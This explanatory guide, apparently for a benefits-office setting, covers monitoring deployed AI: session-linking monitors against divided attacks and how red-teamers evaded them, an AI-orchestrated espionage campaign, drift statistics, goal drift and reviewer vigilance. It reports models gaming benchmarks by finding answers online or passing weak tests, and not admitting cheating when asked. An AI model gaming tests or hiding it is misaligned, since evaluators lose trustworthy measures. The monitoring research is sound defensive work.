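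The person with thirty questions divides the harm deliberately, as does the operator of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* that a user who asks an AI agent to click a button on a website could be testing the site or running a click farm.

The same kind of harm can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose the assistant ends every refusal letter with the address of the nearest free advice centre. That is helpful in any one letter, but 400 such letters in a week could send the centre more people than it can see, and some would miss their appeal deadlines. No user has done anything wrong, so a search for suspicious requests would find nothing. To detect the problem, the office would have to count how often the assistant gives the same advice.

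Detecting deliberately divided harm requires finding a few related sessions among many unrelated ones, and the users may be hiding the connection. Accidental patterns are often common and undisguised, but nobody knows in advance what they look like.

### An espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) documents a case of deliberate division. In mid-September 2025 the company detected an operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

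Each task looked legitimate on its own. The activity was eventually detected because it was sustained. Anthropic then took ten days to map the operation and banned accounts as it identified them.

This is the company's own account, and it doesn't say how many sessions investigators had to connect or how long the group was active before detection. It shows that dividing a harmful task can get past a real provider's safeguards for a while, but not how much sooner a better monitor would have caught the group.

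### Reading one user's sessions together

The easiest way to link sessions is by account. Sumers and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, do this in stages:

1. A language model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. The summary records what the user wanted and any real-world outcome.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user. It describes the overall pattern, grades the potential harm and cites representative interactions.
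3. If a human reviewer agrees that the pattern looks like a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's others.

The random sample matters because a model could support a mistaken conclusion by citing only the interactions that fit it.

Human raters found 96% of the single-interaction summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge harm. Summaries of whole patterns are harder to evaluate because they contain more inference. Sumers and colleagues compared the harm grades with human judgements but did not report the grades' detection or false-alarm rates. They report that the system flagged some dangerous uses that weren't in its written list of harms. A classifier trained on fixed categories might well miss such uses.

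Grouping by account fails when one person uses many accounts.

### Linking sessions across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for that situation. For each new request, it does the following:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the request with its conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
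2. A second model converts the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The system compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters, which are groups of similar requests from all users. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. Each cluster stores its most suspicious requests. If the new request scores high, or if enough moderately suspicious requests have accumulated in the cluster, a language model reads the new request and the stored ones together and decides whether to refuse it.

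Comparing a request with the cluster centres takes far less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. Few requests reach the last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay.

Brown and colleagues hid simulated hacking campaigns among harmless conversations. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation as a false alarm if the monitor refused anything in it.

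| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linked conversations | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Linked conversations | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Linked conversations | 85.0% | 4.30% |

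Linking requests helped at both levels of background traffic. But the ordinary monitor caught more than half the campaigns without it, so the pieces can't all have looked harmless. A campaign consists of many requests, and any of them might look suspicious. The linking monitor relies on these weak signals, because it triggers a review only when a cluster contains several moderately suspicious requests. If all thirty questions about benefit rules scored near zero, the second model would never read them together. The results therefore apply to harm whose pieces are faintly suspicious, and provide little evidence about cases where every piece looks harmless.

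False alarms are also a problem. In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a false-alarm rate of 1.47% means refusing something in about 400 of the harmless ones. Real services probably have a larger share of harmless traffic, and Brown and colleagues found that the advantage of linking narrows as that share grows. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so a newer model might do better.

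Six people with full access to the monitor then spent two months trying to defeat it. They found that related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. The final version therefore compares each request with several clusters. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reuse variants of the same prompt across accounts. Brown and colleagues say that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

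### Models that game the same tests

Accidental patterns can distort the tests used to compare AI models. In late 2025, CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, used a language model to look for cheating in its records of past tests. People then confirmed each case of successful cheating.

One of the tests was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises in which an agent has to find a secret string. GPT-5 found the solution online in three cases, and its predecessor o3 did so in one. The submitted strings were correct, so the automatic grader passed them. On a test made from 498 real software issues, o4-mini passed five tasks with code changes that satisfied the unit tests but didn't properly fix the problem.

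A reader could recognise each of these cheats from one trace, so the harm doesn't exist only in combination. Comparing traces shows whether the model or the test is at fault. On CVE-Bench, where agents have to exploit a known software flaw, several models from OpenAI and Anthropic got the required result without using the flaw, often on the same tasks. That suggests those tasks have loopholes, which would inflate the score of any model that found them.

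Cheating is also easy to miss in a small sample. CAISI warns that spot-checking may miss infrequent behaviour. A reviewer who read 20 randomly chosen traces out of o4-mini's 498 would have about a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the five that contain cheating.

Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. Every model tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess the secret string, and none succeeded. CAISI's tool may have missed cases, and these models are now old. But according to CyberScoop, the UK's AI Security Institute found that all the newer models it tested, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, also tried to cheat. They didn't reliably admit it when asked, so questioning a model can't replace reading the traces.

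### Diagnosing a whole collection of traces

CAISI was looking specifically for cheating, whereas *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for broader questions, such as why an agent keeps failing. A coordinating model sends out "scouts", which read a sample of traces and propose explanations. "Investigators" then test each explanation against every trace and label it confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. The final report contains only confirmed findings, with the share of traces affected and references to examples.

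In one such case, an agent used Python on 112 exam questions that it got wrong. In 94 of those traces, the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model. The agent cross-checked its work in 19 traces but never noticed the error, because it only tested whether the calculation was consistent with itself. Any single trace would reveal only one wrong calculation, so it took the whole collection to show that this kind of error was the agent's main problem and that cross-checking didn't fix it.

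Manglik and colleagues tested whether such reports are useful by having software engineers use them to improve an agent that edits spreadsheets. The original agent passed 27.0% of held-out tasks. It passed 57.4% after engineers worked from an Insights Generator report, and 43.2% after others worked from a report by Claude Code with helper agents. The six engineers in each group all read the same report, so the experiment is better evidence about those two reports than about the tools that wrote them. On a harder set of professional tasks, the agent scored 20.49% with the Insights Generator group's changes and 18.40% with the Claude Code group's, compared with 19.44% unmodified, and the difference between the groups could be chance (p = 0.053). Twelve experts rated the two tools' individual findings almost the same, at 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5, though they often disagreed with one another.

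A run on the two simpler benchmarks cost about $44 on average and took 48 minutes. With longer traces and no spending limit, a round cost about $174, or $19 with a cheaper open-weight model.

The tool is better at finding common patterns than rare ones because its scouts start from a sample. Suppose five related traces among 10,000 make up one divided attack, and a scout reads 50 at random. The scout has about a 2.5% chance of reading at least one of the five and about a 0.02% chance of reading at least two, the minimum for noticing a connection. Manglik and colleagues designed the tool for agent developers and didn't test it on divided attacks.

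### What linking costs

The benefits office can connect thirty questions asked over a month only if it keeps everyone's questions for that month, along with some record of who asked them. People ask the office about illness, debt and violent partners, so deleting questions after a week would protect them better. But the office would then miss anyone who spread their questions over a longer period.

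Linking also produces false connections between unrelated people. Ten thousand users form about 50 million pairs. Even if the office wrongly linked only one in a million unrelated pairs, it would create about 50 false links. Some mistakes would repeatedly affect the same people. A welfare adviser who helps many applicants asks much the same questions as someone writing a guide to fraud, and people who share a library computer may look like one person.

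Harm can also be divided among providers. Anthropic notes that it can see only how people use Claude. If someone puts ten questions to each of three companies' assistants, no company sees all thirty. Anthropic calls for companies to share information about threats, but pooling users' conversations would give more companies access to everyone's records. Sharing descriptions of confirmed campaigns would expose less, though one company has to find a campaign first.

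The office can also look for the harm where the pieces are combined, in the claims it already holds. Those written from the same guide might name the same employer or contain the same unusual wording.

### Summaries that protect privacy

One reply to the privacy objection is that a provider can study patterns without anyone reading individual conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system groups similar summaries, discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and has a model describe each remaining group. Another model then removes any description that still contains private information.

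Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them.

For safety work of this kind, however, Anthropic turns off Clio's minimum group size and final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results back to accounts. The most private version of Clio would help with the advice-centre problem, which the office could fix without knowing who received which letter. But it would discard a group made up of one person's thirty questions, because the minimum size is meant to hide such groups.

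Tamkin and colleagues list other limits of Clio. It doesn't detect rare behaviour, even when that behaviour is serious, and can miss misuse spread over several companies' models. It excludes some customers whose agreements forbid keeping their data. Because Clio's groups can include innocent people, Anthropic doesn't ban accounts just for appearing in one.

Hiding the conversations also makes mistakes harder to find. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups each use Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only categories and percentages. Some of their questions produced misleading categories, which were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations.

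Clio also has no mathematical guarantee of privacy. In Anthropic's test on 5,000 conversations, no private information reached the final descriptions. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the synthetic chats they targeted. Anthropic later commissioned an outside audit of the pilot data, and the auditors couldn't identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider an attacker like theirs, and that publishing the summaries gives such an attacker more reason to try.

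## Drift: changes that appear only over time

An office that keeps its old decisions can also compare this month's with last year's, though keeping them may reduce privacy. Suppose the benefits assistant got 5% of decisions wrong in January and 7% in June. A wrong decision from June looks just like a wrong decision from January, so the office can detect the increase only by counting mistakes across many decisions.

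Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the model, or the relation between them, measured against a stated reference period. The choice of reference period affects what an office can detect. If the error rate starts at 5% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point every week, it roughly doubles in a year, but an office that compares each week only with the week before will probably never notice. Comparing each week with the same fixed month would reveal the rise. When the office deliberately changes something, such as the rules its AI assistant consults, it needs a new reference period.

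Rao and colleagues list detecting drift among the challenges of monitoring deployed AI, and how often to monitor as an open question.

### Four sources of drift

The inputs can change. Suppose the assistant gets 2% of cases with printed payslips wrong and 12% of cases with handwritten invoices. If 70% of applicants send payslips and the rest send invoices, the overall error rate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 12% = 5%. Then a factory closes, many of its workers become self-employed, and the share of payslips falls to 50%. The error rate rises to 7%, although the assistant handles each kind of document exactly as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

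The right answer for a given input can also change, which statisticians call concept drift. Suppose the income limit for a household of two rises from 2,150 to 2,250 on 1 April. An applicant who earns 2,200 should be refused in March and approved in April. If nobody updates the assistant's copy of the rules, the assistant will start wrongly refusing such applicants on 1 April, even though the model and the applications haven't changed.

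A supplier can change the model, or the software and hardware that run it. For instance, it might save money by serving a compressed version of the model under the same name.

Finally, an agent can drift from its instructions during one long session. An assistant told to handle claims in order of arrival might start handling some out of order after reading fifty emails about urgent cases.

### GPT-4 in 2023

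One dispute shows how hard it can be to say what has changed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of two OpenAI models on the same questions. In one task, the models were told to reason step by step and decide whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4, because the June version skipped the reasoning and almost always answered that the number was not prime.

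In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023) argued that the paper showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not the loss of ability that many readers took it to prove. They said that a model gets its abilities from months of expensive initial training, while cheaper and more frequent fine-tuning affects which abilities it displays. The paper's first version had tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they added 500 composite numbers, they found that GPT-4's March version almost always guessed "prime" and its June version almost always guessed "composite".

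Chen and colleagues' revised paper, the source of the figures above, uses 500 primes and 500 composites, and the fall still appears. But its composites are easier to identify than those Narayanan and Kapoor used, which were all products of two primes with no factor below 30. The revised paper draws from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. A model that answered "composite" to every number ending in 5 or an even digit, and "prime" to everything else, would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as GPT-4 in March. This doesn't prove GPT-4 worked this way, but it makes the score weak evidence of skill at testing for primes.

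The instruction to reason step by step also accounts for much of the fall. Without it, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%. So there is strong evidence that the model's behaviour changed, but only weak evidence that it lost ability. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this distinction is little help to someone whose product has stopped working because a carefully tuned prompt no longer has the same effect.

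OpenAI had labelled the two versions separately, so the comparison isn't evidence of a hidden change. Detecting a hidden change requires repeated measurements of a service that is supposed to stay the same. In an early attempt, *ChatLog* (2023) put the same questions to ChatGPT every day and every month. According to Chen and colleagues, most of the shifts it found on common benchmarks were below 5%.

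### Faults that evaluations missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three faults in the systems that run its Claude models:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change to how the company spread its traffic made this worse on 29 August, and at the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
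- From 25 August, a misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely. A few users who wrote in English got Thai characters in the middle of an answer.
- In late August, new code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug.

Users began complaining in early August, but their complaints were hard to tell apart from the usual ones, and Anthropic did not start investigating until late August. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

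The small share of affected requests also made detection difficult. Suppose 5% of answers were wrong to begin with and every misrouted request got a wrong answer, which surely overstates the damage. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the error rate only to 5.76%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that small, Anthropic would have needed about 14,000 labelled answers from before the fault and as many from after it. (A label records whether an answer was right.)

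The fault affected some users more than others, which the average didn't show. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests tended to go there too, and about 30% of the people using Claude Code had at least one message misrouted. Separate error rates for each server would probably have given a clearer signal.

Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones and by adding tests for unexpected characters. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users and build better tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy.

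Users noticed a decline again in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April, traces it to three changes in the product around the model:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion was repeated on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive.
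- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short.

Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop. The deletion bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Claude Opus 4.7 later found the bug when Anthropic gave it the faulty change and all the related code, but Opus 4.6 didn't. The company now plans to evaluate every change to the standing instructions on each model, release risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the public version of Claude Code.

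The model and the API (the interface other companies' programs use to send the model requests) were unaffected, so a test of the API would have found nothing. Test questions asked in new sessions would have missed the deletion bug because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle.

InfoQ (2026) reports on Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. Counting actions can detect this kind of shift without anyone labeling answers as right or wrong. The symptoms closely fit Anthropic's account, although that account doesn't confirm everything in the audit.

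Both of Anthropic's accounts describe the company's own faults, and they are more detailed than providers' accounts usually are. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a status notice from 27 October, said only that the company was investigating a potential issue with three API services. It didn't say whether answers had become worse or just slower.

### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

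Customers can check for some changes themselves. A language model computes a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these values in a test that sends only the letter "x" and asks for one token back. The values fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the test compares averages:

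1. Collect the same number of responses from the reference period and from now.
2. For each token, find the average log probability in each group and the absolute difference between the two averages.
3. Take the mean of these differences over all tokens.
4. Mix the responses, split them at random into two groups, and recalculate the mean difference. Repeat this many times.
5. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a difference at least as large as the real one, conclude that the API has changed.

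Chauvin and colleagues tried the one-letter test on 290 deliberately altered copies of five small models. When they compared a random result from an altered model with a random result from an unaltered one, the altered model had the higher score 91.5% of the time. The figure was 87.8% for a 100-question algebra test and 67.0% for a method that compares longer responses. Running the one-letter test every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for the algebra test and $146 for the longer-response method.

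They also tracked 189 endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of these affected models with publicly available weights, which users might expect to stay the same. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change. Nobody has confirmed the changes, because two of the providers the researchers asked wouldn't share details and two didn't reply.

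Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, return log probabilities. They therefore developed a test for model changes that needs only the output. They set the randomness of the output to its minimum, so the model normally gives the same first token every time. But for some inputs two tokens are tied, and the model alternates between them. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, and the model then always gives the same token.

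The test uses five such inputs and samples each three times. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model would give the same token in all three samples 25% of the time, so the result from one input could easily be misleading. If the inputs vary independently, this would happen on all five only about 0.1% of the time.

Daily tests of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. In one, the provider Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model on 29 January 2026, as its public changelog confirms. The overall rate was about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, but the earlier study used different endpoints and a different method, so comparing the two rates doesn't show that changes have become more common.

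These tests show that something has changed, but not whether the answers have become worse. A customer could use one to decide when to run a more expensive check, such as a fixed probe set (saved cases with known answers).

Reusing the same cases in each run reduces the number needed. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 77%. With new cases each time, the office would need about 2,900 per run to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. With the same cases, only the answers that change matter, so about 600 cases are enough if 5% of all answers go from right to wrong and 2% go from wrong to right. The office should also run the set on a schedule, since some changes won't trigger the cheaper test. But a probe set can't reveal problems with kinds of cases it doesn't contain.

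### Comparing the applications themselves

To find out whether the inputs have changed, the office has to compare the applications people actually send. The population stability index, or PSI, does this for anything the office can sort into categories:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − rᵢ) × ln(aᵢ ÷ rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the share of category i in the reference period and aᵢ is its share now. When payslips fall from 70% to 50% of cases and invoices rise from 30% to 50%, the PSI is

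(−0.2) × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.7) + 0.2 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.17

A common rule of thumb from credit scoring treats a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large shift. The rule can mislead in small samples. With ten categories and 100 cases from each period, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9 × (1/100 + 1/100) = 0.18. With 2,000 cases from each period, the average is about 0.009.

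Free text doesn't fall into categories so easily. The office can instead convert each application's meaning into numbers (an embedding) and run a two-sample test. One such test calculates

average similarity within the reference period + average similarity within the current period − 2 × average similarity between the periods

If nothing has changed, applications from different periods resemble each other as much as applications from the same period, and the result is close to zero. Splitting the applications at random, as in the API test, shows how large a result chance could produce. The office can instead train a classifier to guess which period an application comes from. If the classifier does better than chance on applications it wasn't trained on, the two periods differ.

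But a shift in the inputs may be harmless. If a fifth of applicants switched from paper payslips to digital ones and the assistant read both equally well, the PSI could still be 0.17. The embedding test can also flag harmless shifts, and with enough data it will detect differences too small to matter. An alarm is therefore a reason to label some of the new cases, but it doesn't prove there is a fault.

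The opposite problem, where performance falls while the inputs stay the same, is worse. The new income limit makes it wrong to refuse applicants for earning between 2,150 and 2,250. If those people are 4% of applicants and the assistant keeps applying the old limit, its error rate rises from 5% to about 9%. But the applications and letters look the same as before, so no test can detect the problem without using the new rule or the correct answers.

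### Steady accuracy and shrinking variety

Accuracy can also stay the same while the outputs become less varied. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) simulated five weeks of output from a recommendation system, with 100 outputs a week. The outputs came from 20 categories in the first two weeks, then from 8, and in the last week from 3, with most from a single category. Accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 throughout, while the number of categories divided by the number of outputs fell from 0.200 to 0.030.

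This is a small demonstration on invented data. Pandey fixed the accuracy in advance, so the experiment shows that accuracy and variety don't have to change together, but not how often they diverge. Pandey reports seeing the same pattern in a real system but gives no data for it.

The choice of measure can also hide a collapse, as this experiment shows. Pandey presents entropy, which is highest when outputs are spread evenly over the categories, as an early warning. But the scores for the five weeks were 0.965, 0.979, 0.900, 0.973 and 0.867, so entropy had almost recovered in the fourth week, when 12 of the 20 categories were missing. Judging by these scores, Pandey seems to have scaled each week's entropy by the number of categories still in use, which gives an even spread over 8 categories the same top score as an even spread over 20. If every week were scaled to the original 20 categories,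 the scores would be about 0.97, 0.98, 0.62, 0.68 and 0.32.

### How many errors it takes to see a rise

Input tests can't settle whether the assistant has become less accurate, so the office also has to count errors. To see the error rate rise from 5% to 7%, with 80% power and a 5% significance level, it needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,200

labelled outputs from each period. This is the same calculation as for a gap in refusal rates between two groups, with two periods in place of the groups.

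Comparing whole periods means waiting for each one to end. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, updates after every output. Its running total starts at zero, rises by 0.336 for each error, falls by 0.021 for each correct output, and never drops below zero. The office investigates when the total reaches a threshold.

An error is 0.07 ÷ 0.05 = 1.4 times as likely at a 7% error rate as at a 5% rate, and a correct output is 0.93 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.979 times as likely. The two figures, 0.336 and −0.021, are the natural logarithms of these ratios. Adding the logarithms corresponds to multiplying the ratios, so the total measures how much more likely the recent outputs are at a 7% error rate than at 5%. When the total reaches the threshold of 5, they are about 148 times as likely. The total stops at zero because a long good period would otherwise push it far below zero and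 delay a later alarm.

With a threshold of 5, the alarm goes off on average about 1,100 outputs after the error rate rises to 7%. If the rate stays at 5%, false alarms occur about once every 48,000 outputs. An office that labels 100 decisions a day would detect the rise in about 11 days on average and get a false alarm about every 480 days. Lowering the threshold to 4 shortens the delay to about 830 outputs, but false alarms then occur about once every 17,000 outputs. With a threshold of 5, a jump to 15% would trigger the alarm after about 150 outputs.

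The 1,100 isn't directly comparable with the 2,200, because the CUSUM treats the reference rate of 5% as known exactly. Under the same assumption, a single test on one batch would need only about 1,030 outputs. The real advantages of a CUSUM are that nobody has to guess when the change will begin and that it detects large changes quickly. But if the usual rate was actually 6% all along, the CUSUM raises a false alarm about every 3,300 outputs.

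### Looking at the results every day

An ordinary test with a 5% significance level limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% only if the office runs it once. If the office runs it every week and nothing changes, it should expect 2.6 false alarms a year. If it keeps adding data to a single test and checks after every output, it will almost certainly get a false alarm eventually, even if nothing changes.

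Some tests stay valid however often anyone checks them. For example, start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.4 for each error and by 0.979 for each correct output. If the error rate is 5%, the average multiplier is

0.05 × 1.4 + 0.95 × 0.979 ≈ 1

so the score has no tendency to grow. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it will ever reach 20 to 1 in 20. The office can check the score after every output for years and have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in all that time.

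The test uses the same calculation as the CUSUM but without the floor at zero, so it is slow to detect a late change. If the error rate is 7% from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 800 outputs on average. After 10,000 outputs at 5%, the score will typically be so low that a rise to 7% takes nearly another 10,000 outputs to detect. The test therefore suits a new system that may have been faulty from the start, while a CUSUM is better for one that may go wrong later.

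### When labels come late or not at all

The office may not learn for months that a decision was wrong. Suppose it makes 100 decisions a day and learns the right answer to each after 60 days. The CUSUM then takes about 71 days to detect the rise to 7%, and in that time the office makes about 140 more mistakes than it would have at the old rate.

Errors and correct decisions may also become known at different speeds. If the office counts every decision as correct until somebody complains, recent months will look better than they were. If successful appeals arrive within weeks but confirmation that a decision was right takes a year, the first decisions to be labeled will include too many errors, and both the CUSUM and the running score can give false alarms. The office can remove much of this bias by comparing decisions at the same age, for example by using only what it knew about each month's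 decisions 60 days later.

| Test | Effect of late or missing labels |
|---|---|
| PSI and embedding tests | None, but they can't show whether a shift does harm |
| Test of the API | None, but it can't show whether answers got worse |
| Fixed probe set | None until the rules change and the saved answers need updating |
| Error rates in two periods | The result comes late, and labels from appeals alone can bias it |
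| CUSUM | The alarm comes late; counting unlabelled decisions as correct can prevent it |
| Running score | Delay alone doesn't cause extra false alarms, but labels that arrive sooner for errors can |

The office can detect the rise sooner by having officers label a random sample of decisions straight away. If they label 20 a day, the CUSUM needs about 55 days to detect it. But officers may become less attentive or more lenient over time, which would look like a change in the assistant.

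An LLM judge could label every decision at once, but its mistakes would hide much of the change. Suppose it flags 67% of wrong decisions and 11% of correct ones, the rates of the single-model source checkers that Hobbs and Hinson tested. When the true error rate rises from 5% to 7%, the share of flagged decisions rises only from 13.8% to 14.9%. Detecting that rise takes about 15,400 judged decisions per period, compared with about 2,200 if the labels were perfect. If the supplier updates the judge between periods, the share it flags may change even if the error rate doesn't.

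### Agents that drift within a session

An agent in a long session drifts when it departs from the instructions it received at the start. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this drift in a simulation where an agent manages a share portfolio. The agent's assigned goal is either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and it can't do both. It then receives news articles and emails that pressure it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch.

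Each run's drift score measured how far the agent fell short of a baseline run that had no such pressure. If the agent put 80% of its budget into suitable shares in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. All four models, which date from 2024, drifted to some degree. With a plain instruction to maximise profits, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A more forceful instruction reduced drift significantly, and the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

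Newer models drift much less. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a forceful instruction on models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the newer models drifted over 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations.

Several models that had resisted the pressure in their own sessions continued in the wrong direction when they took over a session in which the older GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. Each model ran the trading simulation ten times, and its results often varied a lot between runs. A hospital triage simulation suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting. Models released since may resist better.

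In one version, the goal changed partway through the session. Most models recognised the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept shares they should have sold. A monitor that asked such an agent for its goal would get the right answer and miss the drift, which was visible in the portfolio. Drift also differs from a factual mistake that spreads through later steps, because an agent can drift even when all its information is correct.

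A short test of whether a model follows its instructions is a poor substitute for testing it over a long session. When Menon and colleagues gave models a user message that contradicted their standing instructions, Qwen3-235B followed the standing instructions more often than most models did. Yet it readily adopted GPT-4o-mini's drift.

The benefits office could create the same situation by switching to a new model halfway through a batch of claims and having it continue from the old model's record. To check for drift, the office could start a fresh session with the original instructions and the current claim's documents, but without the earlier decisions, and compare its next action with that of the ongoing session. If the actions differ repeatedly, an officer can check whether something in the earlier decisions justifies the difference.

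## Declining vigilance in human reviewers

The officer who reviews an assistant's work can also become less thorough over time. An officer may open every file in January and hardly any in June, yet the signed letters would look the same, because they don't record how closely anyone read them. The office can detect this decline only by measuring how the officer reviews, whether or not the decline counts as a failure of the AI. Waiting for complaints is a poor substitute because, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, reviewers can be overloaded long before any specific failure gets past them.

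### Why reviewers miss errors

Several different problems can lead an officer to sign a faulty draft, and people often lump them together as fatigue:

- The vigilance decrement is the fall in a person's detection of rare events as time on watch grows. The officer catches fewer errors in the third hour than in the first.
- Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system because it has usually been right. The officer stops opening files after two hundred correct drafts.
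- Automation bias is the acceptance of wrong advice from an automated system. The officer opens the file, finds the household form unclear, and settles on two people because the draft says two.
- Loss of skill means that someone has become worse at doing the task unaided. After a year of letting the assistant look up the rules, the officer no longer knows them.
- The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. It can affect someone who is fresh, skilled and working without AI.

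A break may help an officer who has been reading for three hours, but it won't help one who trusts the assistant too much or has forgotten the rules.

The psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated the vigilance decrement in 1948 with a task modelled on wartime radar. People watched a pointer move around a dial in small jumps, about one a second, and pressed a button whenever it made a double jump. Sessions typically lasted two hours, and detection declined noticeably after half an hour.

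Mackworth's half hour is a poor guide to how long an officer can review letters, because a double jump lasts only a moment, while a draft letter stays on the screen until the officer moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast between vigilance experiments and reading medical images.

Organisations can become complacent too. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger, who warns that companies relax or skip human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger draws on Diane Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance", which describes organisations that get away with ignoring safety rules until the habit becomes part of their culture.

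### Rare errors are easier to miss

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for target objects in an artificial baggage-screening task. People's miss rate was four times as high when 1% of images contained a target as when 50% did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of 40% or more among untrained people when at most 10% of images contain a target.

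The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that improved the detection of rare targets was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. It also increased false alarms.

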